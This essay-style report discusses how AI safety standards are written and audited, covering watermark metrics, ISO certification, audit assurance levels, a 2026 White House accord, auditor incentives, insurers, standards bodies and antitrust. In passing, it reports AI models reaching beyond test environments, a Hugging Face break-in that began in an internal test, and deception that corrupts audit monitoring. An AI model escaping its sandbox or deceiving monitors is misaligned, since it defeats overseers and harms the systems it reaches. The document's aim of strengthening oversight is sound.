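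A standard can specify how providers measure and report watermark performance. Providers should report the false-alarm rate on human writing, and the detection rate for each length of text before and after a fixed set of edits. The standard could also require them to state how many human texts they tested. Showing with 95% confidence that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent human texts with no false alarms, which a large developer can easily collect. The standard should not yet set a minimum detection rate after deliberate attack, because attacks are still improving and nobody has shown what rate would reduce deception.

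## Can anyone check that a standard has been met?

A developer that reports one false alarm in 10,000 for its watermark may have tested it on 30,000 human texts, tested it on 300, or guessed. Most readers of the report cannot find out which. Conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard, ranges from a company signing its own declaration of compliance to a chain in which each checker is itself checked.

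### From a signature to an accredited certificate

| Form | Who does the checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The company, which signs a statement | It marks its own work |
| Customer audit | A buyer, or somebody the buyer sends | Only large buyers can insist on one, and the findings usually stay private |
| Independent audit | An outside firm, usually one the company hires | The company may narrow the scope |
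| Certification | An outside firm that issues a certificate against a published standard | A yes-or-no answer hides how close the company came to failing |
| Accreditation | A national body, which checks the certifier | It covers the certifier's competence, not the company's products |

A self-declaration has some value because a company that signs a false one may be taken to court. EU law relies heavily on self-declaration. Under the AI Act, the provider of the recruitment software in the earlier example can assess itself, because the Act requires an outside assessor for only a few high-risk uses, mainly biometric ones.

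Anthropic's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, is an example of the longer chain. Schellman, an American assessment firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate, which Anthropic announced in January 2025. National accreditation bodies review one another, so the chain has no single body at the top.

Certifiers and accreditors both check only samples. If a company keeps 600 records of AI risk assessments, 12 of them badly wrong, and an auditor reads 30 at random, the auditor has about a 54% chance of seeing none of the 12. The accreditor watches only some of the certifier's audits and may never look at this company.

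### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

The certificate attests that the company was running a management system that met the standard, within a stated scope, when the auditors visited. It doesn't attest that any model is accurate, secure or safe. The scope may be a single product, so a buyer should ask for the scope and the list of controls the company chose to leave out. Certifiers normally review the documents first and then visit to check practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year, and a developer may release several models between visits.

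ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, which forbid certifiers to consult on systems they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to have audit teams that understand AI and its particular risks, and to allow enough time for the size and complexity of what they audit. These rules are sensible, but the company still chooses and pays its certifier. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so certifiers worked for a year and a half without the auditing standard meant to go with it.

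### What an auditor could conclude at each level of access

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in which outsiders with access to confidential information verify a leading developer's safety claims and compare the company's practices with relevant standards. These would be separate from management-system audits, which were never meant to establish whether such claims are true. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) and describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

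| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, some with filters off; a few internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability | Abilities that only skilled testers bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Faults in anything outside the sample; hidden training runs |
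| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, constant monitoring, any member of staff | The company made no large undisclosed training run | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

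AAL-1 was the best that existed when the proposal came out in January. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and thought AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good argument for going beyond AAL-1. It began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, and an auditor who spent three weeks querying a released product would have had no reason to look there. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models used only internally. They also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, such as when the developer replaces the model. That suits AI much better than a three-year certificate.

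The scheme's weakness is that its levels describe only what goes into an audit. Nobody has measured how many faults an AAL-2 team finds that an AAL-1 team misses, or whether two AAL-2 teams would agree. Planting known faults, as in the check on red teams, would give a first answer. Many of the contributors also work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, so they would gain if companies bought more of it. The levels are still useful as labels, because a customer would learn much more from "audited at AAL-1" than from "independently audited".

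### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a two-page accord with six technology companies. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed for their companies, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

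- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any fault;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
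- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company acts on them.

Recent disclosures prompted the clause on hacking. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the companies. The White House statement that followed, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists Musk's company as SpaceX.

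| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that no date is set for finishing an audit.

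Supporters of the accord rely on the companies' interest in avoiding disaster. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" because a serious failure would put them at risk, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The accord doesn't provide for the companies to inspect one another, only to meet regularly to work on standards. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though with questions still open. Another advantage is speed, since six rivals agreed to outside audits without waiting for Congress. The text allows that the steps may later become law.

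Critics object mostly to what the accord leaves out. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. Another professional auditor, in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. Both auditors' trade would gain from such rules, but they are probably right, because a customer who can't tell a thorough audit from a quick one has little reason to pay for the thorough one.

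### Auditors first, standards later

Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate "as intended", so the company sets the benchmark it is audited against. Suppose one company gives itself a day to review each alert about a model leaving its test environment, and another gives itself two weeks. If each meets its target 98% of the time, both get a clean report. But the attack on Hugging Face spread through several internal clusters in one weekend, so a review two weeks later would have been too late to stop the spread.

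The companies are due to sign contracts with auditors at least a month before the deadline for their minimum internal standards, and nobody has promised a common standard by any date. Such contracts normally settle the scope, the access and the fee, so the terms of an audit may be fixed before there is a standard to audit against. The White House statement also describes hiring the auditor to "monitor model safety", which is a different job from the one in the accord. That may only be loose drafting, but a contract could easily copy it, and somebody else would then have to check the auditor's work.

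There is a reasonable case for hiring auditors before standards are set. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it reported, and whether the version it tested is the one it sells, without a common standard. Auditors with inside access to several companies would also learn which controls exist and which ones fail, which standards committees badly need to know.

American financial auditing developed partly in this order. In 1938 investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had reported roughly $20 million of assets that didn't exist. Its auditors had followed accepted practice, which did not require them to inspect the stock in the warehouses. The profession made such inspections standard the following year.

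So the companies can still meet the December deadline, but they should treat the first audits as fact-finding. The reports should list what the auditor examined, what the company refused to show and which assurance level the work reached. They should not use the word "compliant". Rules for auditors' conduct are further along. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, under which evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and their pay can't depend on the result. The six companies could write those terms into their contracts this month.

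### The Gujarat experiment

Even an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on the result may not be independent, because they may still hope for next year's contract. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years.

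| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | By lot |
| Payment | From the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Rechecks | No routine ones | A second team repeated a random sample of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay in the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the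 worst polluters. Because the trial changed everything in the table together, it can't show which change had the largest effect.

The six AI companies have until the end of 2026 to hire their own auditors, on roughly the terms Gujarat used to have. Brundage and colleagues had instead called for progress by that date towards a system in which audited companies don't pay their auditors directly.

The comparison with pollution audits is limited because a second engineer can put the same probe in the same chimney, while much of an AI audit is a matter of judgement. But some findings are factual, such as whether an approval exists or whether a test gives the reported score. Suppose a report contains 100 such findings and a second team rechecks 20 of them at random. If the auditor falsified five of the 100, the second team has a 68% chance of picking at least one of those, and if the auditor falsified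 ten, the chance is 90%.

There are also fewer auditors to choose from, because not many organisations can assess a leading model. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put much money and effort into reducing AI risk. If all sides accepted the list of auditors, choosing from it by lot would at least prevent a company or political faction from picking a sympathetic one.

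The most important difference is what happens after a bad report. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, so an accurate report gave the owner a reason to pollute less. Under the accord, the report goes to a committee of the company's own board. Better incentives for auditors could therefore make reports about AI companies more accurate without changing what those companies do.

Even so, this was a randomised trial of auditing itself, which is stronger evidence than a standards committee has for almost any other practice in AI safety. It supports a method requirement for appointing auditors (the wording is invented):

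> A body independent of the developer shall draw the auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms and pay that firm a fixed fee from a common fund. A second team shall redo the checks behind a random fifth of the auditor's factual findings.

At the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit, the fund would need at least $6 million a year for the six companies, plus the cost of rechecks. Any one of the companies could easily afford the whole sum.

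### Could insurers enforce standards?

An insurer who believes a false report may have to pay a claim, whereas an auditor may lose nothing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that insurers ask which standards their customers have passed an audit against, and perhaps refuse to cover customers that have passed none. It cites Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

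Insurers are not yet doing much of this for AI. Most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies that don't mention it and aren't priced for it, according to Trout and colleagues, and some insurers have begun to exclude it. A careful company therefore gets little or no discount.

Insurers lack the loss data to test whether a standard reduces claims. Suppose 1% of companies without a certificate make an AI-related claim each year, and a good standard would halve that rate. By the formula used for uplift trials, an insurer would need about 4,700 certified companies and as many uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year. By the end of that year, most of the companies would be using different models. The comparison would also have the same selection problem as the Cyber Essentials figures.

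Trout and colleagues accept that loss models will lag behind the technology and suggest setting prices partly by performance tests and red-teaming. This is practical, but the insurer would then depend on the same test scores, and nobody has established how those scores relate to real harm. Their proposal for a shared incident database is more promising. If insurers recorded each customer's test results alongside its claims, they could eventually learn which tests predict losses, and standards committees could use those findings.

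A second difficulty is that AI losses may all arrive at once, because three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million in a given year is less than 1 in 500. If every loss comes from the same fault in the same model, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. In that case, it could collect premiums for decades without learning whether its standards work, and then go bankrupt.

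Insurers' incentive to prevent harm to third parties is also limited to what a court would make the customer pay, up to the policy's coverage limit. Competition can weaken their requirements too, since an insurer that insists on a $1 million audit may lose customers to one that sends a questionnaire. For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues themselves look to special institutions and government guarantees.

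The lead author's firm, AIUC, has a commercial interest in the idea because it offers its own certification for AI agents, AIUC-1. Desai describes a joint offering by AIUC and the American accountants' institute that combines this certification with a conventional examination of a company's controls and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Quarterly tests are a clear improvement on annual visits. Insurers could reasonably require something similar for everyday losses, such as an agent issuing wrong refunds, because such claims should be common enough to expose a bad standard within a few years.

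## Which bodies are in a position to write credible standards?

AIUC wrote the standard it uses to certify AI agents. Nothing prevents this, because anyone may publish a document and call it a standard. Most buyers cannot check the evidence behind such a document, so they have to judge it partly by who wrote it. The writers need expertise and access to the models, and they should be independent of the companies that will have to comply. They should also let outsiders object, and finish while the models the standard covers are still in use.

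### The World Trade Organization's six principles

Trade law offers an existing, partial test of which bodies can write credible standards. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. The treaty doesn't list the bodies whose standards count, so in 2000 a WTO committee adopted six principles for writing them.

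- Transparency: anyone interested can find out what the body is working on and has time to comment.
- Openness: bodies from every WTO member can join on equal terms.
- Impartiality and consensus: the procedure favours no supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile opposing views.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets a real need, keeps up with science and, where possible, sets performance rather than design.
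- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating the work of others.
- Development: poorer countries can take part in practice as well as on paper.

The principles can determine the outcome of a trade dispute. Mexico argued that a regional agreement's definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna was an international standard. The WTO's appeal judges rejected that argument in 2012 because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation.

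But five of the six concern procedure, and none requires the writers to have tested the product. A committee could follow every procedural rule and still adopt something like NIST's old password formula. Preferring performance over design also means preferring result requirements, which the evidence on AI seldom supports. The table therefore uses broader criteria to compare the four routes.

| Route | Expertise | Access to models | Independence | Openness | Speed |
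|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International committees (SC 42) | Strong on standards, thinner on the newest models | None of their own | Countries vote, but companies employ many of the experts | Any country can join; most texts cost money | About four years for ISO/IEC 27090 |
| European committees (JTC 21) | Similar, plus legal review | None of their own | Similar, but the Commission checks the result | European members vote; others mostly comment | Over three years for the first standard with legal effect |
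| Government institutes | Strong on testing, with small staffs | Only if developers agree | No product to sell, but ministers control the budget | Varies; NIST takes public comments on drafts | Months |
| Industry consortia | Strongest on the newest models | Direct, through members | Weakest | Whatever the founders choose | Potentially weeks |

SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee, comes closest to the WTO's principles. China and the United States both take part, which is not true of the network of government institutes that wrote the July guide to benchmarks. That network's only African member is Kenya, according to the AI Security Institute. Although every country can have a vote in SC 42, not every country has an expert to send. Employers usually pay for committee members' time and travel, so a large developer can follow a four-year project much more easily than a consumer group can.

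### Europe's missed deadlines

European committees have the narrower task of turning a particular law into engineering requirements. An annex to each harmonised standard matches its clauses to articles of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague match weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely. The European bodies can also develop a text in parallel with ISO and IEC, which reduces duplication.

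This route produces the standards with the most legal force, but it has been slow enough to change the law's own timetable.

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the AI standards, with a deadline of 30 April 2025 |
| October 2025 | With the deadline missed, CEN and CENELEC aim for the last quarter of 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties |
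| May 2026 | Parliament and the member states reach a deal on new dates |
| October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first of the standards to give a presumption of conformity |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for uses such as recruitment, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products such as toys, a year later than planned |

The delay had some justification, since without standards each provider would have had to devise its own way to prove compliance. But the delay also means that slow drafting can postpone a legal duty, and many of the drafters work for companies subject to that duty. There is no good evidence that anybody stalled on purpose. Still, the Commission's proposal would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, up to a final deadline, which would have rewarded stalling. Parliament and the member states sensibly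 chose fixed dates instead. If the standards are late again, the Commission can write its own "common specifications".

Standard-setting in Europe is only partly open. Groups representing consumers and workers can take part in drafting but have no vote. In March 2024, however, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had to release harmonised standards on toy safety to two campaigning organisations, because such standards form part of EU law. The same reasoning should apply to harmonised standards for AI.

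Neither JTC 21 nor SC 42 has models of its own to test. The Commission's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but has no duty to share what it learns with a standards committee.

### A small American centre close to the White House

Government institutes come closer to combining technical knowledge with independence from the companies. How close depends on their funding and on who directs them. An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), found serious problems with both at CAISSI, the American testing centre.

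The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a mid-level audit costs $1 million, so auditing each of the six companies in the September accord once would take more than half of the centre's annual budget. In April the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

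Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Their anonymity makes this weaker evidence than the budget figure. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, including reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

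Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since developers are more likely to cooperate with an office that has the president's attention. But prominence doesn't help a standards committee that can't see the centre's results. A useful safeguard would be a rule requiring the centre to publish every completed evaluation after a set delay, with only the dangerous details removed. White House staff could still read reports early, but they could not quietly withhold them.

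NIST has continued to publish guidance during the halt. It released its draft vocabulary of attacks on 9 November, the day after the Associated Press report, and its draft on evaluating uplift on 24 November. These drafts describe how others should classify attacks and test for uplift. A committee that wants to turn them into standards also needs reports on actual models, which would show whether such methods work.

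### The standard with a suspected backdoor

NIST has learned from experience that a standards agency can depend too heavily on another part of government. In 2006 it published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that software uses to make encryption keys. The NSA, which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, had promoted the method and supplied its constants.

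The generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, so sP means P added to itself s times. Each round has two steps:

output = the x-coordinate of sQ, without its first 16 bits

next secret = the x-coordinate of sP

Working out s from sQ is practically impossible, so the output looks safe. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees one output, tries all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and finds the candidates for sQ. Multiplying the right one by d gives

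d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next secret. The spy can use a little more output to tell which candidate was right, and then predict all later numbers and the keys made from them.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They could not show that anybody knew d, and nobody has publicly shown it since. NIST kept the method and did not advise against using it until September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that NSA had deliberately weakened it. NIST dropped the method from a revised draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015.

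A panel of outside experts reviewed the affair in 2014 and concluded that NIST should hire more cryptographers and be able to assess NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted a written procedure for its cryptographic standards, based on principles such as transparency, openness and balance. The procedure provides for public comment and open acknowledgement of NSA's contributions. The law still requires NIST to consult NSA, and NSA is a named co-author of the October guidance on incidents during AI training.

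Openness alone would not have been enough. The 2007 warning was public, and committees of national experts had also accepted the same generator into an international ISO standard. NIST lacked enough independent expertise and a rule requiring the removal of any constant that nobody could justify. CAISSI now faces developers that know far more about their models than it does. If a company supplies the test questions or the grader for a standard, the committee should ask for replacements that outsiders can generate themselves, as NIST should have done with P and Q.

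### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed to create a standards body themselves. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He wanted substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for specialists and computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). His proposal was based on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves.

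Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was also weighing an independent regulator with industry input. A draft executive order then stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes this to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, and says the White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first.

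Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing an AI safety standards body before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

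李 lists what SAFA would cover:

- support for outside testing of models before release;
- rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- how companies carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- qualifications for independent auditors.

SAFA would also define which models need evaluation. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISSI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. SAFA does not seem to have launched by early December.

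The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. SAFA would have no regulator above it, and nothing reported so far would require a developer to join or stay.

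The case for self-regulation is that the companies have the models, the specialists and the money. They also share an interest in avoiding a disaster, as supporters of the September accord argue. American nuclear operators had the same interest after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit and grade plants. Many people credit the institute with making the industry safer, but its inspectors had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant.

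Where no such authority exists, the record is worse. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. Members reduced their pollution no faster than other chemical firms, and perhaps more slowly, probably because heavily polluting firms could join to improve their reputation without changing their practices. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, similarly concludes that self-regulators in finance can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

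Smaller developers complain instead that the rules may keep them out. The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with those laboratories, so the charge serves its interests, but the cost of compliance gives it some support. A compulsory $1 million audit would cost 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $10 million. 李 reports that SAFA's first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though its rules could reach them later, and they would then have to meet standards that three of their rivals had written.

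The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that whether a FINRA-style body would be viable depends on its design. For SAFA, the most important choices are who can vote and who can overrule it. SAFA would be more credible if its founders held a minority of votes, if it published its drafts and the comments on them, and if CAISSI or a similar agency could reject a rule. The present plan does poorly on the WTO's principles because three companies from one country are choosing SAFA's leadership and scope.

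### When rivals may agree on rules

Competition law limits what such a body can do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as agreements to fix prices. They usually judge shared technical standards by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

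A safety rationale does not fully excuse restraints on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. Ten years later the Court heard a case against makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring, who wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a widely used fire-safety code. The code's expert committees had approved plastic, but the steel interests recruited 230 people to join the standards association and vote at its annual meeting, where plastic lost 394 to 390. The Court refused to protect the steel makers from antitrust liability.

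The antitrust risk rises with the strength of the requirement. Rivals who agree on a method for counting successful prompt injections give buyers better information and still compete on the result. If they agree not to release any model above a certain score, they are agreeing to withhold products from the market, even if their motive is sincere. An agreement to slow development goes further. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's phrase accuses them of trying to keep competitors out.

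The head of the Federal Trade Commission has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead. However, the risk of a lawsuit is real. A case brought in September alleges that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

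Most standards work probably needs no antitrust exemption. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing arrangements already leave room for joint safety work. One is a 2004 law that limits the damages a standards organisation can face if it notifies the authorities and runs an open, balanced process. The law doesn't protect the companies taking part, so SAFA's founders would still face some risk.

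The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't say how many experts replied, so the survey is weak evidence. The experts' practical suggestion is still good. Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" stating whether the department would challenge the plan. SAFA could do this before it launches and publish both the request and the answer.

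European competition law also favors open standard-setting. The Commission's guidelines treat a standards agreement as normally harmless if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and access to it is on fair terms. The first two conditions closely resemble the WTO's principles, so a consortium that opens its process to everyone affected also reduces its legal risk.

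### Best practice first, formal standards later

The British government wants to combine the routes. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) proposes that the institute work with developers and others on best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. It gives priority to risks that arise while a company is still developing a model, where rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices. The institute says it does not want to mandate requirements.

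ETSI's EN 304 223 is a recent precedent for this order of work. It came only eleven months after the British code of practice it is based on, compared with four years for ISO/IEC 27090. But it mostly requires activities, which are much easier to agree on. A method for detecting whether an agent in training is trying to escape its test environment would take longer to standardize, because somebody would first have to show that it works.

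The institute is well placed to find out because it has tested leading models for three years. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to compel access to models and relies on the laboratories' goodwill. It may therefore hesitate to recommend a practice that an important developer dislikes, and outsiders would not know that it had held back.

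Starting with guidance also risks letting "best practice" come to mean whatever the largest companies already do. If the institute gives a formal committee only a text that every developer has accepted, the committee will have little basis for asking for more. The institute should also hand over the trial results, the practices that failed, and the proposals that companies rejected, with their reasons. The committee could then tell whether a requirement was left out because it was technically unsound or only because companies found it inconvenient.
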